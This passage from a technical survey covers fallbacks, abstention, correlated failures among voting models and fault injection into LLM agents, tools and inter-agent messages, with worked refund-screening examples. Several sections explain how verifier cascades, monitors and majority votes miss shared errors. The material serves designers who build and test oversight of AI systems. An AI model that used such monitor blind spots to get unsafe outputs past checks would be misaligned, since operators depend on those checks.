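For refunds, let p be the probability that a request is unsafe, given all the information available to the combiner, and let c be the cost of a review. The expected cost is pR for accepting and 1 − p for rejecting, and the system should escalate when c is smaller than both. For a split request, p is 18 / 103.5, or 17.4%. At R = 100, accepting costs 17.4 and rejecting costs 0.83, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.83, the same limit as before. When both specialists approve, p is only 0.12%, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.12.

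With R = 100 and c = 0.5, the system should escalate every request with p between 0.5% and 50%. The lower limit is so close to zero because accepting an unsafe request is so harmful.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a system answers only if its chance of error is below 20%, and lowering that limit to 19% makes it withhold 10 more answers. Each of those answers had a 19% to 20% chance of being wrong, so the change removes about two errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold.

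This works only if the probabilities are correct, and in practice a model has to estimate them. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, counts the reject option among "safe fail" mechanisms, along with electrical fuses and the dead man's switches on trains. A model usually uses this option when a case lies close to the boundary between two classes. In regions with few or no training examples, however, the position of that boundary depends largely on the model's built-in assumptions, so distance from it means little. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, however confident the model is.

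### Safety wrappers

The safety wrapper of Zoppi and colleagues lets a classifier withhold its doubtful answers. The withheld share of all answers, φ, includes both wrong answers (φ_m) and right ones (φ_c). Withholding them lowers the error rate from ε to a residual rate, ε_w.

Their wrapper, SPROUT, calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some depend on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers, some on whether other classifiers agree with it, and one on how unusual the input looks. A separate model made of 30 decision trees then decides whether to withhold the answer. The researchers trained that model on the behavior of eight classifiers on 29 datasets and tested it on four more.

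Khokhar and colleagues later compared several designs on a harder task, which included kinds of attack and equipment failure that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The table shows two results from the first study and four from the second.

| Classifier and task | Type of check | Errors before | Errors left | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
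| Logistic regression, network attacks | SPROUT | 22.6% | 0% | 22.6% | over 99% |
| Decision tree, network attacks | SPROUT | 14.8% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 60% |
| Random forest, metro equipment | Input and confidence | 12.6% | about 0% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Random forest, network attacks | Input and confidence | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Logistic regression, network attacks | Confidence only | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |
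| Decision tree, network attacks | Confidence only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0% | none withheld |

The last column also shows when a wrapper is worth using. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an omission has a loss of c, the wrapper changes the expected loss from ε to ε_w + cφ. This is an improvement when c is less than φ_m / φ, the share of withheld answers that were wrong. The wrapper on the random forest for network attacks removed four-fifths of the errors, but it is worth using only if an omission is less than 44% as bad as an error.

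Both confidence-only checks withheld any answer with a probability below 80%. This rule withheld most of the logistic regression's answers but none of the decision tree's, because the tree always reported a probability of 100%. A threshold that works for one specialist can therefore be useless for another.

A simple wrapper can only remove answers, but a combiner can also use abstentions as evidence. In one of the designs that Khokhar and colleagues tested, a second-level classifier read the answers and confidence scores of several wrapped classifiers. It learned that an abstention often meant an anomaly, so it turned some abstentions into correct verdicts. This works only when there are two possible verdicts. A retailer whose identity specialist times out mostly on forged documents could likewise treat a timeout as a warning sign.

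### A hierarchy of fallbacks

Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe a system that combines several of these responses. The payment company Trustly uses it to assess fraud risk with data from customers' banks. The design addresses four types of failure:

1. Data is missing because a bank or other provider is unavailable.
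2. Data arrives but is corrupted.
3. The model itself is unavailable.
4. The model responds too slowly to some requests.

Trustly's main model handles a payment if everything works. If a group of input features is missing, the system switches to a model trained without that group. Trustly could instead make the main model robust to missing data, but Polleti and colleagues argue that the effects of a failure would then be hard to predict. A model that never used the missing data performs as it did in testing.

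The second step deals with a model that is slow or briefly unavailable. The system can retry the main model or use any other available model. It decides whether to retry based on the payment, the chance of another failure and the extra time needed. If the client waits at most 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100 milliseconds, the system can make three attempts, but then no time is left for a fallback. Running the fallbacks in parallel with the main model solves this problem but requires more computing, so the researchers suggest doing it selectively, for example for large payments.

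If the system can't reach any other model, it uses a small one built into the payment application. This model needs few features and little memory, and it can run even if only the application server is working.

Preparing for every combination of missing data takes many models. With three feature groups, A, B and C, there are six possible fallbacks, three that use two groups and three that use one. The paper gives the maximum for N groups as N factorial, which happens to be right for three groups but is wrong for four or more. The correct formula is 2^N − 2, which gives 14 fallbacks for four groups and 1,022 for ten. Keeping only the N single-group models would cover every case in which some data remains. The researchers recommend comparing the models in advance and dropping any that add little. If a model that uses C alone does as well as one that uses B and C, the larger model is unnecessary.

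Polleti and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a model finds fraud without flagging honest payments. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary fallback was about 9%. The gap for the built-in model was 58%, but fewer than one payment in ten million reached it. They do not report how much fraud got through during failures or compare the fallbacks with holding the payments. Their results show that most fallbacks were nearly as good as the main model, but a comparison of costs would be stronger evidence for using them.

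### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is one permitted way to meet this requirement. The article does not specify whether systems should fail open or closed.

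The Act's preamble describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its predetermined limits, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page. AESIA's guide for providers goes further, combining escalation with a fail-closed default. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a period established as safe.

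As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I

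Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Act's prohibitions already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists eight that took effect in February 2025, including a ban on social scoring. It also lists a ninth, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect this month. None requires a fallback. The overview's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring and sorting job applications, but not refund checks.

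### Failures that trigger no response

The main weakness of all these plans is that they start only after something detects a failure. A specialist stuck on "approve" still answers promptly and in the right format, so the combiner never uses the fallback. Trustly's design has the same gap. Polleti and colleagues list corrupted data as a failure type, but their system switches models only after a feature group is flagged "unhealthy", and they do not explain how to detect corrupted values that look normal.

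The usual approach is to monitor the specialists while they work, which can reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The simplest monitor is a timer that raises an alarm if a model takes too long or finishes suspiciously fast. Other monitors check for unusual inputs or low confidence. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that checking a prediction directly is usually hard, since a system that could do it easily might not need the prediction. It suggests observing the effects instead. For example, a train's safety controller can brake when a motion sensor detects that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve.

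The results for SPROUT suggest that a model's own confidence is a poor warning signal. In the model that decided what to withhold, two measures of agreement between classifiers had importance scores of 0.29 and 0.19, where all the scores add up to 1. The two measures based only on the classifier's own probabilities scored 0.04 and 0.03. Comparing models does not help, however, when they all make the same mistake.

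Monitoring a specialist's verdicts over many cases can catch some failures that no single case reveals. In the refund example, a working specialist approves 86.5% of all requests, so it has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of approving any given 50 in a row, while a specialist stuck on approve is certain to approve them all. If the retailer suspends a specialist after 50 consecutive approvals, a stuck specialist causes, on average, less than one additional unsafe acceptance before it is suspended.

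The same monitor cannot detect a specialist that approves 86.5% of requests at random, because that approval rate is normal. The system now accepts 16.6% of unsafe requests instead of 2.8%, almost as many as with a stuck approver. To catch this fault, the retailer has to compare verdicts with known answers, for instance by regularly sending the specialist ten unsafe test requests. A working specialist approves six or more about once in 7,000 such tests of ten, while the random one does so more than 99% of the time.

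Such tests find only the failures that the test cases cover. Models tend to fail on particular kinds of input. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. Tests that include no wheelchair users would never reveal this failure.

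## Why several specialists fail together

Adding a second obstacle detector to the one that misses people in wheelchairs helps only if the second detects the people the first misses. If both were trained on pictures without wheelchairs, it probably won't. The voting figures so far are based on the assumption that specialists err independently, which doesn't hold for common-cause failures like this one.

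A shared cause of error can outweigh all the other errors even if it is fairly rare. In the refund example, a 2-of-3 vote accepts 2.8% of unsafe requests if the specialists err independently. Suppose that for 5% of unsafe requests, all three read the same outdated customer record and approve. The vote then accepts 5% + 95% × 2.8% = 7.7% of unsafe requests. A 3-of-5 vote lowers the error rate from independent mistakes from 2.8% to 0.9%, but if the two new specialists read the same record, the 5% remains and the total is still 5.8%.

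### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that it was used mainly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are trying it again.

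The case for multi-version programming rested on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

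The programs were good; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ), and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁ = Σ P₀pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

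A majority vote of three programs failed, on average, on about 40 inputs in a million, roughly 18 times fewer than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the specification required. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This second fault made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, including every time the first failed. Knight and Leveson attribute both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear on these points. Even the program by the most experienced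 real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critic was Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming. He and his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance in their own study of six programs, only one pair was identical.

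In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs, and different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also cited a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The team's development process was close to the one the critics recommended, so this replication is the strongest evidence against the critics' explanation.

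Another criticism was that a majority can produce a wrong output only if its members are wrong in the same way. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the voter detects the disagreement, so the failure is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no output is also a failure. The criticism also does not apply to a system whose specialists return only "accept" or "reject", because two wrong votes on the same case are always identical.

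Neither side showed how much diversity improves reliability in general. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that it clearly brings some gain, but that there is no agreement on how much. Experiments may never settle the question for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. US aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

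### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. In the notation of *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs developed separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

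E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often the specialists would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any difference in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

In the refund example, each specialist approves 10% of unsafe requests. Suppose a tenth of the unsafe requests are skillful forgeries, and each specialist approves a forgery with probability 55% and any other unsafe request with probability 5%. The average is still 10%. A 2-of-3 vote now accepts 57.5% of the forgeries and 0.7% of the rest, or 6.4% of all unsafe requests instead of 2.8%.

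Unsafe acceptance rises from 6.0% with five specialists to 6.2% with nine, and it approaches 10% as the group grows further. Each specialist is more likely than not to approve a forgery, so a majority vote in a large group almost always approves forgeries, even though it is almost always right about easy requests.

A later extension of the model covers specialists built by different methods, A and B. It replaces the variance with the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than under independence. This is the theoretical argument for making specialists deliberately different, since building them separately is not enough.

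### The epistemic cut

Difficulty is one common cause, and a shared source of information is another. He and Yu propose a measure of how exposed a vote is to shared sources. They start with a list of *root faults*, such as a corrupted database or a broken tool, and record which reviewers each fault can reach. The *structural epistemic cut*, κ_E, is the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorize an action. For an m-of-q vote, with D(c) as the set of reviewers that fault c reaches,

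κ_E = the smallest |C| for which the union of D(c), over all c in C, contains at least m reviewers.

Each reviewer can also make its own error, which counts as a root fault that reaches only that reviewer. The cut is therefore never larger than m.

One of their test cases is a proposal to delete a read replica, a copy of a database that answers queries. Deletion is safe only if the replica has no active queries and is less than five seconds behind the main database. It has three active queries, so the proposal is unsafe. Three sources report on its activity:

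- A monitoring service wrongly reports zero queries.
- Network records show active client connections.
- The database engine's own status report shows active transactions.

If all three reviewers use the monitoring service, one fault reaches all of them and the cut is 1. If each uses a different source, the false report reaches only one reviewer, and the other two should reject the deletion and outvote the first. A 2-of-3 vote then has a cut of 2, because a second source would have to fail to expose a second reviewer. If approval had to be unanimous, the cut would be 3.

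Adding reviewers without raising the approval threshold cannot increase the cut, because any group that could authorize the action before still can. If two approvals suffice and two reviewers share a source, an error in that source can still lead both to approve the action, even after a fourth or fifth reviewer with a separate source is added. To prevent this, the designer has to replace one of the two, give one of them different evidence, or require more approvals.

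The cut also depends on how far back the designer traces the sources. Two reviewers who use different interfaces seem to have a cut of 2 under unanimity, but if both interfaces query the same database, the cut is 1. Discovering a shared dependency can therefore lower the cut but never raise it. He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval takes at least κ_E root faults if the map of dependencies is complete and every wrong approval results from a fault on the list. The cut does not measure how likely those faults are, and two unreliable sources could fail together more often than one reliable source fails.

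### The simulation of shared sources

He and Yu simulated votes with one corrupted source. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the vote approved.

| Reviewers | Sources | 2-of-3 vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model used three times | One shared, corrupted | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | One shared, corrupted | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model used three times | Three, one of them corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |
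| Three different models | Three, one of them corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These reviewers are simple programs rather than language models. Each approves with a probability that the researchers set, depending on whether the fault reaches it. The "different models" differ essentially only in their labels, so the first two rows are similar because of how the simulation was designed, and they provide no evidence about real models. The simulation checks that the mechanism works as the theory predicts. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks, including the replica deletion, for tests with real models.

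With separate sources, a 2-of-3 vote can approve an unsafe action only if at least one reviewer with correct information makes a mistake, which explains the remaining 6.7%. Separate sources also made the fault easier to notice, because the reviewers disagreed in about 91% of cases, compared with 26% when they shared the corrupted source.

A shared source is dangerous if it reaches enough reviewers to decide the vote. When a corrupted source reached two reviewers, a 2-of-3 vote approved 86.7% of unsafe actions, but a 3-of-5 vote approved only 11.6%. When it reached every reviewer, groups of five or seven approved every unsafe action, while a single reviewer approved 96.2%. The larger groups did slightly worse because the majority outvoted the occasional reviewer who resisted the false report.

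### Why more checks reach a ceiling

Many systems let a language model's answer through only if it passes several checks in a row. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes what happens when the checks share a blind spot. (These are checks that must all approve, unlike the cascades in which a cheap model passes hard cases to a stronger one.)

Let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so α varies. If the checks are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that pass k checks is E[α^k], the average of α^k over all wrong answers. Ignoring the variation would give (E[α])^k instead.

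The table uses Han's example, in which each check alone accepts 30% of wrong answers and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers accepted, if independent | Wrong answers accepted, with shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first check removes most of the unconvincing errors, so the errors that reach later checks are more likely to pass. In this example, the first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 51%, the third 62% and the fifth 74%, even though the later checks are no worse than the first.

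In the example, each additional check still removes some errors. If a share b of wrong answers passes every check of this type, there is a hard limit. The unsafe acceptance rate can't fall below b, however many checks the designer adds. If p₀ is the share of answers that were right to begin with, the share of right answers among those that pass can never exceed

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)b).

With half the answers right and a blind spot of 10%, the limit is 91%.

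Adding checks can even make results worse if the checks also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, one check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those that pass rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, most of the right answers have failed at least one check, while the most convincing wrong answers still pass.

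Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. Han cites Tsui's 2025 study of 14 open models as evidence that large blind spots exist. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when they checked their own work, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Estimating the correlation between checks takes only two verdicts on each of many wrong answers, but measuring the ceiling is much harder. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per answer barely distinguished errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty did distinguish them. With an unlimited number of checks, errors that always pass impose a ceiling of 91%, while errors that pass 97% of the time impose none.

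### When a unanimous vote needs checking

Systems often accept unanimous votes and send close ones to a stronger model or a person. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows when it is better to check the unanimous votes instead. The paper models nine voters that each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In 10% of cases, a *shared-failure state*, caused for example by a misleading document they all received, raises each voter's error rate to 80%. Within each state, the voters' errors are independent.

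Without a shared failure, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. In the shared-failure state it is wrong in 98.04%, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%. About 85% of these errors come from the shared-failure state. The majority vote is still more accurate than a single voter, which would be wrong in 26% of cases.

Suppose the system has the resources for a verifier with a 2% error rate to decide roughly a quarter of the cases. The best choice depends on how misleading the shared evidence is.

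| Voters' error rate in a shared failure | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When each of the nine voters has a 90% chance of being wrong in a shared failure, checking close votes is worse than checking at random. All nine are wrong together in 38.7% of shared failures, but all nine are right together in only 13.4% of ordinary cases. As a result, 24.3% of unanimous votes are wrong, compared with 20.8% of 5-to-4 votes, so the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

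All of this requires a verifier that does not share the failure. If, during a shared failure, the voters err 80% of the time and the verifier is always wrong, letting the verifier decide every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than using no verifier. The calculation also assumes known error rates, which an operator would have to estimate by checking a sample of cases at each level of agreement, including unanimous ones.

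### Seven medical systems

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases, mostly orthopedic and nearly all with medical images, to seven AI systems from different providers, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. An orthopedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to the patients, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 21% of the answers passed.

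All seven systems failed on 11 of the 32 cases. On one hip X-ray, for example, all of them missed the same second fracture. But the systems fail so often that all seven would have failed together on about six cases even if each had failed independently at its own overall rate. Pairs of systems agreed 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected by chance. This excess is evidence of shared failure, but it is much smaller than the 11 joint failures alone would suggest.

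On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. This may be partly because several of the wrong options were answers that systems had already given in the free-response version. The researchers also selected cases that they expected the systems to fail, so the results do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary practice. None of the systems expressed doubt or declined to answer on a case that it failed, so a combiner would have received no warning.

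### Fourteen decision models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a larger test in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using fast models that choose an AI agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. They could then find cases where a model answered every factual question correctly and still chose a wrong action.

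Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time and could handle enough of the inputs. On 141 situations, all 14 got the facts right and the action wrong. To estimate how many such situations would occur by chance, the researchers shuffled each system's errors among situations of the same type and difficulty. The expected number was zero. At least half of the systems shared 56% of all these errors, compared with 16% in the shuffled data.

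Six of the 14 systems are Qwen3.8-27B or modified versions of it, so the group is less diverse than it looks. Some of the errors may also reflect overly strict grading. In three simulated environments, between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer. These two problems probably don't explain all the shared failures, since the systems also include models from other families and GPT-6.1 found the official answer in some of the 141 situations.

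GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, was right in 88% of all the situations but in only 40% of the 141 that all the fast models got wrong. A designer who used it as a backup and assumed its errors were independent of theirs would expect it to be wrong in 12% of those 141, but it was wrong in 60%.

For some of these errors, changing the input helped more than changing the model. In artificial tasks where a few facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action, a fast model called JEV answered almost all the factual questions correctly but chose the right action only 79% of the time. Adding JEV's own answers to its input raised its accuracy to 97%. On the original benchmark, the same method improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points, because the factual questions often didn't cover what the decision depended on.

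### Eight identical wrong answers

Asking one model several times is the weakest form of redundancy. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the medical exam benchmark MedQA, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level benchmark, 79% of unanimous votes were wrong.

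The vote cannot distinguish these cases from correct agreement, so the researchers designed a counter-evidence test. The model writes search queries meant to find support for other answers. The system retrieves documents using these queries, and the model answers the question eight more times with the documents in view. It is instructed to consider the challenge but is free to keep its answer. The score is the share of new answers that match the original.

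Agreement on a wrong answer changed under this pressure 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and agreement on a correct answer 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. The test therefore misses the large majority of errors, which persist against opposing documents just as most correct answers do. If those rates applied to the 746 questions, the test would change 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers and 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones. A changed answer is a reason to escalate the question, but in most escalated cases the original answer would be right.

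Wang and colleagues also measured whether the eight explanations support one another, since a shared guess may come with eight different justifications. The system used both signals to decide when to abstain. It answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. That error rate is lower than 13.4%, but almost half of the questions went unanswered.

### Different models or different evidence

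Using different models helps when one has a fault that the others do not share, but the gain can be small. Han cites Kohli's 2026 finding that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of equally correlated votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. By that formula, two effective votes out of nine correspond to a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.3 effective votes.

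Using different evidence helps when the fault lies in a record, a document or a tool. If the retailer's order database contains an old delivery date, three models from different companies will all receive the same wrong date. A single model that also checks the courier's records might detect the error. This fits the tests by Zheng and colleagues, in which the checker with an independent copy of the data approved far fewer unsafe proposals than the one that shared the agent's source. But the two checkers also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence.

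Separate sources do not protect against a fault in a model that all the reviewers share. In their comparison of models and sources, He and Yu excluded such faults. If these faults were included, three copies of one model would have a cut of 1 even with three separate sources. Separate sources also do not help when every model misinterprets correct information, as the seven medical systems did with the hip X-ray.

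He and Yu propose a controller that enforces separation when a decision is made. After a vote to approve, the controller reconstructs which sources each reviewer used and calculates the cut. If the cut is below a required minimum, the controller blocks the action until the system has changed the reviewers, the evidence or the voting rule and collected new votes. If the origin of a reviewer's information is unknown, the controller treats the source as shared. This is cautious, but a system with poor records of its sources would block many safe actions.

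## How failures are injected into models, messages and tools

In systems built on language models, one specialist's failure may change how the others behave, although the voting calculations assume that it does not. If a tool breaks, an agent may try again, switch to another tool or make up an answer, so researchers have to cause the failure and observe what happens.

### The procedure

Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards to see how a computer responded. Others later bombarded hardware with radiation, and software testers changed lines of code or intercepted a running program's calls.

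The experimenter chooses a component, a fault, a starting time and a duration. In the refund system, for example, the identity specialist could approve every request from the 200th until the end of the test. LLMFI, the injector described in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), creates faults inside a language model and has separate parts for setting the fault's type, location and timing.

The experimenter runs the same cases with and without the fault. The fault-free runs should also pass through the injector, set to change nothing, because an injector that slows or reformats messages could affect the results by itself. The experimenter also has to check the logs to confirm that the fault occurred in each faulted run, since the comparison means little otherwise.

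Let r₀ be the unsafe acceptance rate without the fault and r₁ the rate with it. A fault present for a share q of all requests adds q(r₁ − r₀) to the long-run rate. In the three-specialist example, a specialist stuck on approve raises unsafe acceptance from 2.8% to 19%, but if this happens during 1% of requests, the long-run rate rises by 0.16 percentage points. Injection measures r₀ and r₁, but q has to come from records of real operation.

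### Tool calls

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP-Injector can garble a few characters of a tool's response, replace about a third of its words, return the wrong type of data, return an error message, delay the response by 30 seconds or never respond.

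To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers collected problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads, of which 13,824 described a failure with a clear type and duration. MCP-Injector draws faults in the same proportions: 71% are error messages, 19% are wrong or malformed outputs, and 10% are late or missing responses.

The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector changing nothing, and with the injector introducing faults. Another language model graded the resulting 1,350 runs, or "cells".

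Running the injector without introducing a fault had little effect. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but 420 of the 450 faulted runs still finished. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would therefore have missed most of the damage.

The larger model gave no measurable protection against faults. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller model and finished 91.1% of its faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. The uncertainty is large enough that either model could have a modest advantage, and both belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

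### Messages between agents

A message between agents can be lost or damaged even if every agent works correctly. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an interceptor between sender and receiver. The interceptor could drop a message, remove part of it, corrupt its meaning, replace it with an outdated one or delay it past its deadline. In fault-free runs, messages passed through the same interceptor unchanged.

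The main experiment covered 100 tasks, three models and three ways of organizing the agents. Each combination of task, model and workflow had three runs under each of seven conditions, one fault-free and six faulted, for a total of 18,900 runs. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker's evidence goes through a verifier to a deciding agent. The flat workflow adds a direct path from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates the task and makes the decision.

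The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Its advantage comes from the direct path, which carries a copy of the evidence that the interceptor has not touched. When the worker's evidence message was lost, the flat workflow succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. When an earlier message was lost, before the worker had any evidence to send, the difference was less than 0.7 points. A second path helps only if the fault cannot reach it. In a smaller follow-up test, all 18 flat runs failed when corruption reached both paths.

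Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether failures were visible. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the evidence message was lost or late.

The scoring rule affects these results. For some tasks, success required both a correct answer and the expected supporting evidence. The researchers counted one run with a correct answer as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing. A retailer that must be able to justify its refunds might want this rule, but one that cares only about correct payments would measure less harm.

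### Model calls on the same trace

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that combines fault injection with *tracing*, which records each step of a run and its connections to other steps. The tool can delay model calls and simulate timeouts, network errors, rate limits and malformed model outputs. A delayed call keeps its usual place in the trace, with a label giving the fault's type and the rule that caused it. Developers can then compare normal and faulted runs step by step to find where a run went wrong.

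The researchers delayed the first model call of the planning phase by one second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They used 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task in each condition. The average increase was 1.05 seconds in a small demonstration with two agents. In ChatDev, a larger group of agents that design, write and test software, the average increase was 48.1 seconds, although the median was only 13.9.

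Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev result as a small delay cascading through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain much of it. A one-second pause does not change the text that the next agent reads, and agents that write software can take very different amounts of time on the same task. The gap between the mean and the median shows that a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Comparing fault-free runs with one another would help separate the two explanations, but the study does not report such a comparison.

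### Corrupted weights

A specialist can also fail because its hardware damages the model itself. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight. They chose two because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. The damage lasted for the whole run, so every call used the same faulty model.

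The study included 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task. On a test of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average output grew by 51%. Most of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word) until it reached its length limit. A simple monitor of output length could reveal this failure.

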